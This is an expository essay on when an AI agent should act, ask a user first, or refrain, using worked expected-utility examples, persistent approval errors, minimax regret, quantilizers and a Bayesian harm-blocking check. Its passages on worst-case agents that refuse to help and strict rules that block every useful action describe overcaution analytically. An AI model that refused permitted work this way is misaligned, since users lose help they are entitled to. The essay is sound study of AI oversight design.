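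When the loss is 10,000, the user's approval is no longer reliable enough to justify acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for an agent that can check a fact with a fallible test. Above a certain loss, no test result would make acting worthwhile, so the agent should abstain without running the test. In the example, that threshold is about 9,400.

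When the loss is only 2, the agent does better to act without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting has a further advantage when the user can correct the result afterwards, because the agent also learns what she wants from her correction.

With the original figures, observing is the best choice when *p* is between about 1 in 14,000 and 8.5%. The agent should act if *p* is lower and refrain if it is higher. Medicine has a similar range. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) describe two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. The standard formulas leave out the cost and danger of the test, so de Rooij and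 colleagues warn that testing can be the wrong choice even between the thresholds.

The hardest figures to estimate are *a* and *b*. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios about when an AI agent should ask before acting, three computer science students independently judged what the agent should do. Their agreement on whether it should act at all was 0.54 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people disagree this much about which actions are acceptable, an agent's error rate depends partly on whom the designers ask.

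A high *c* can also make it better for the agent to look for the answer elsewhere first. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent does best to search for the answer itself and ask a person only after a certain number of searches fail. That number increases when the burden of asking becomes large enough.

### An agent that is wrong about the risk

Now suppose the true risk is still 1%, but the agent believes it is one in a million. The agent calculates that acting is worth 0.999 and observing 0.930, so it acts without observing. It expects to gain 0.07 by doing so, but at the true risk, acting is worth 9.83 less than observing.

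The agent makes the same mistake with any estimate below 1 in 14,000. Underestimating the loss can also lead to it. If the agent knows that the risk is 1% but thinks the loss would be 5 instead of 1,000, it values acting at 0.94 and observing at 0.92.

### Why asking again may not help

If one answer isn't reliable enough, the agent can ask again. Suppose the user wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions, so asking once is worth −0.08. If her mistakes are independent, requiring two approvals reduces this rate, *a*, to 1%, and requiring three reduces it to 0.1%. But each extra question subtracts another 0.02 and gives her another chance to reject a good action. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. When a person's answers are wrong 10% of the time and she discounts each further step by 1%, the machine does best to ask for confirmation once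 before acting.

Some mistakes repeat, however. If a plan has a harmful side effect that the user doesn't notice, she will approve it on Monday and again on Friday. The agent's human model may also misinterpret her answers in the same way every time, as the delivery robot did with the form that came already ticked. Let *f* be the share of harmful actions that get through however often the agent asks. If each of the others has a 10% chance of getting through each time, then after *n* questions

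*a* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.1^*n*

and *a* can never fall below *f*. The table shows what observing is worth if the agent acts only when the user approves every time.

| Approvals required | No persistent errors | *f* = 2% | *f* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.98 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

When *f* is 10%, no number of questions makes observing better than refraining. The agent can't discover this from the answers, because a persistent error makes them consistent even when they're wrong. If the agent treats consistency as a sign of accuracy, it will expect asking three questions to be worth 0.78, when the actual value is −0.22.

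To get below this floor, the agent needs evidence whose errors have different causes. For example, a second person might notice the side effect that the user missed. If each of them always misses 10% of harmful actions, and their blind spots are independent, both will always miss only 1%.

### Small risks that add up

Even when observing is the best choice, it leaves some risk. With the original figures, 1% of the actions are harmful and 1% of those get through, so the agent causes the loss in 1 out of 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance that this happens at least once is

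1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

An agent that maximises expected utility accepts this risk because the benefits of about 1,100 decisions make up for one loss of 1,000. But in a true catastrophe, L would be larger than everything the agent could gain over its 10,000 decisions. L would then be at least about 9,200, and observing would be no better than refraining. Designers therefore have to compare the loss with everything it would put at risk, not just with the benefit of one decision. To keep the total risk below 1%, the agent could cause the loss in only about one decision in a million, which would require *a* to be 0.01%.

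The 63% figure depends on the decisions being independent. Suppose instead that the agent's human model has a 1% chance of letting every harmful action through and a 99% chance of stopping them all. The average risk per decision is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 1%. However, if the model has this flaw, the agent has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within its first hundred decisions. If thousands of machines use the same model, the flaw endangers all their users at once.

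### How far to trust a tiny probability

An agent that calculates a risk of one in a million assumes that its model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for scientific reports on possible disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the report's argument is sound, the report gives only P(X | A), while the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

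Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

The same correction can change what the agent should do. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model has a serious flaw, and a 10% chance that the action is harmful if the model is flawed. The risk is then about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. This is above the threshold of 1 in 14,000, so the agent should ask.

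Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that serious flaws are at least this common. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium.

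Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk of one such disaster at the RHIC collider at less than two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a gap. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but anyone alive to consider the question must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected estimate was lower still, at under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw didn't show that the collider was dangerous. It did show that experts could rely on a faulty safety argument for years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about a later collider, for which a physicist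 mentioned a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure far smaller than the chance that such an estimate is wrong.

A flaw could also mean the risk is smaller than the report says, but Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate so close to zero has hardly any room to fall. They also argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel.

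It is harder to reply when somebody does describe how the disaster could happen. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the "Pascal's mugging" objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can rule out an action by claiming it risks a large enough loss. In the calculation above, a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing 10¹⁵ counts as much as a certain loss of 1,000.

The formula also requires P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which by definition the argument can't supply. Ord and colleagues suggest finding the value at which the decision would change, and asking whether anyone has a good reason to assign a lower one. If the agent's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the agent should skip the question only if it has a good reason to think that the action would be harmful less than 7% of the time when the model is flawed.

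The agent's designers can do something similar in advance. Asking loses 0.07 if the true risk is one in a million, while not asking loses 9.83 if it is 1%. If these are the only two possibilities, the agent should ask whenever the chance of the higher risk is above 0.7%. Designers could therefore set a minimum for the agent's estimate of the risk of an irreversible action. The agent would then ask many unnecessary questions, but each would lose little. The minimum is itself a rough guess, but as *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues, nobody can avoid such guesses when doing nothing is only one of the options.

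### Choosing a rule for the uncertainty that remains

The agent may still not know which utility function is right. The next table splits the original example into the case where the action is good and the case where it is harmful. Regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice in the same case.

| Choice | If the action is good | If it is harmful | Expected utility at *p* = 1% | Largest regret |
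| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1 | −1,000 | −9.01 | 1,000 |
| Observe first | 0.93 | −10.02 | 0.82 | 10.02 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Expected utility favours observing. It makes full use of the probabilities, so it offers no protection if they are wrong.

An agent that plans for the worst plausible case, as the robot that avoided lava did, ignores how likely that case is. Here it refrains, and it would do so even if the user never made mistakes, because observing would still be worth −0.02 in the harmful case. It gives up 0.82 per decision and won't ask a question that would almost certainly allow it to help. Planning this way also doesn't protect against a harm that the agent's prior excludes.

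*Minimax regret* chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. It also refrains in the example, but it would observe if *a* were below about 0.1%, because the small loss from asking a question would then matter less than the benefit of 1 that refraining gives up. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two rules in a system that questions people about their rewards. Minimax-regret policies would have left people with much less actual regret than worst-case policies.

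#### Asking about side effects

Zhang, Durfee and Singh combine minimax regret with a strict safety rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their example, a robot has to switch something off at the other end of an office. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows that it may change some things and must not change others. It treats anything it is unsure about as forbidden, but it may ask the user about a limited number of these uncertain things.

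Suppose the robot has a safe route worth 0, a route over the carpet would be worth 10, and a route through the door would be worth 8. It can ask only whether the carpet is allowed or whether the door is. If it asks about the carpet, its largest possible regret is 8, which occurs if the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed. If it asks about the door, its largest possible regret is 10, so it asks about the carpet.

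Zhang and colleagues tested their method on small grids with ten carpets. It always found the question with the smallest maximum regret and took much less computation than checking every question. A simpler method that built up the question step by step did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind when the robot could ask about more.

A badly chosen question can't make this robot unsafe, because the robot changes only what the user has explicitly allowed. But it may take a long detour to avoid changing something that nobody cares about. The method also assumes that the user answers correctly, that the robot knows exactly how its actions affect the world, and that its list includes everything the user cares about. In the calculation above, the method sets *a* to zero.

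#### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits the damage without requiring the agent to know what would be harmful. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that starts with a distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%.

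No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. If people doing a job cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000 decisions. This holds even if the agent's utility function ranks the most dangerous actions highest.

Over 10,000 independent decisions, however, the people have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 9.5%, or 63% if it picks from the top 1% of actions. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of distribution. They also give up most of the benefit of excellent plans that people would rarely think of.

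#### Blocking actions that might be harmful

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a check that blocks an action if its risk might be too high. They compare it to consulting a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The safe choice is to go by the member who predicts the most harm.

The check considers a set of theories about the world and includes each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. It then uses the highest risk that any included theory predicts. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0, 2% and 60%. The average risk is 0.78%, so an agent with a limit of 1% would go ahead if it used the average. With α = 0.05, the check includes the first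 two theories and puts the risk at 2%, so it blocks the action. With α = 0.005, it includes all three and puts the risk at 60%.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the check has at least a 1 − δ probability of never underestimating the true risk. For 99% confidence and a prior of 1 in 1,000, α must be below 1 in 100,000. With α that small, the check must account for very unlikely theories, so it will block many harmless actions. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list.

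Bengio and colleagues tested the check in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward passes a certain level. The check blocked almost everything when α was near 0, which kept both explosions and reward low, but it blocked little when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did not consistently do better than using the average risk.

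### When doing nothing also does harm

Doing nothing has been worth 0 so far, but a patient who gets no treatment may die. Suppose instead that doing nothing loses 20, whether the action would have been good or harmful, and that rejecting the action after asking also loses 20.

| Choice | If the action is good | If it is harmful | Expected utility at *p* = 1% | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
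| Act | 1 | −1,000 | −9.01 | 980 |
| Observe first | −0.07 | −29.82 | −0.37 | 9.82 |
| Refrain | −20 | −20 | −20 | 21 |

Expected utility still favors observing, but if nobody is available to answer, it now favors acting. Minimax regret now favors observing too. Under the worst-case rule, the agent still refrains and takes a guaranteed loss of 20, because observing could lead to a loss of almost 30. Bengio and colleagues' check only determines which actions to block, so it leaves out the consequences of blocking them all. Designers could also apply it to doing nothing, but if it then rejected every option, they would need another rule to choose among them.

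Doctors deal with this problem when they suspect tuberculosis but can't confirm it. In the studies de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, expected-utility calculations mostly favoured treatment once the probability of the disease reached 2–3%, while most doctors said they would wait until it was 20–50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by the disease. A designer who counts only the harm an agent actively causes gives the agent the same preference.

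The patient's condition also matters. In a study that gave doctors hypothetical cases of patients with HIV, the doctors were willing to treat a stable inpatient for suspected tuberculosis when its probability was about 80%, but an unstable one when it was only 3.4%. These thresholds implied that testing was worthwhile at probabilities between 8.2% and 97% for the stable patient, and between 0.08% and 23% for the unstable one. When waiting is more dangerous, doctors have reason to start testing at a lower probability, and also to treat without testing at a lower one.

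A strict safety rule can also rule out every useful action an agent could take. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) note in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* that a robot can avoid every side effect by staying where it is, but then it never reaches its goal. Their robot therefore asks questions until it finds a permitted route or establishes that none exists.

The robot can settle this quickly if it chooses its questions well. Suppose two routes cross the same carpet, but one also requires opening a door and the other moving a box. The carpet has a 50% chance of being allowed, and the door and the box each have a 60% chance. If the robot asks about the carpet first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. If it starts with the door or the box, which are more likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24. When no permitted route exists, the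 robot tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely. She must decide whether leaving the task undone is worse than one of the side effects she has forbidden.
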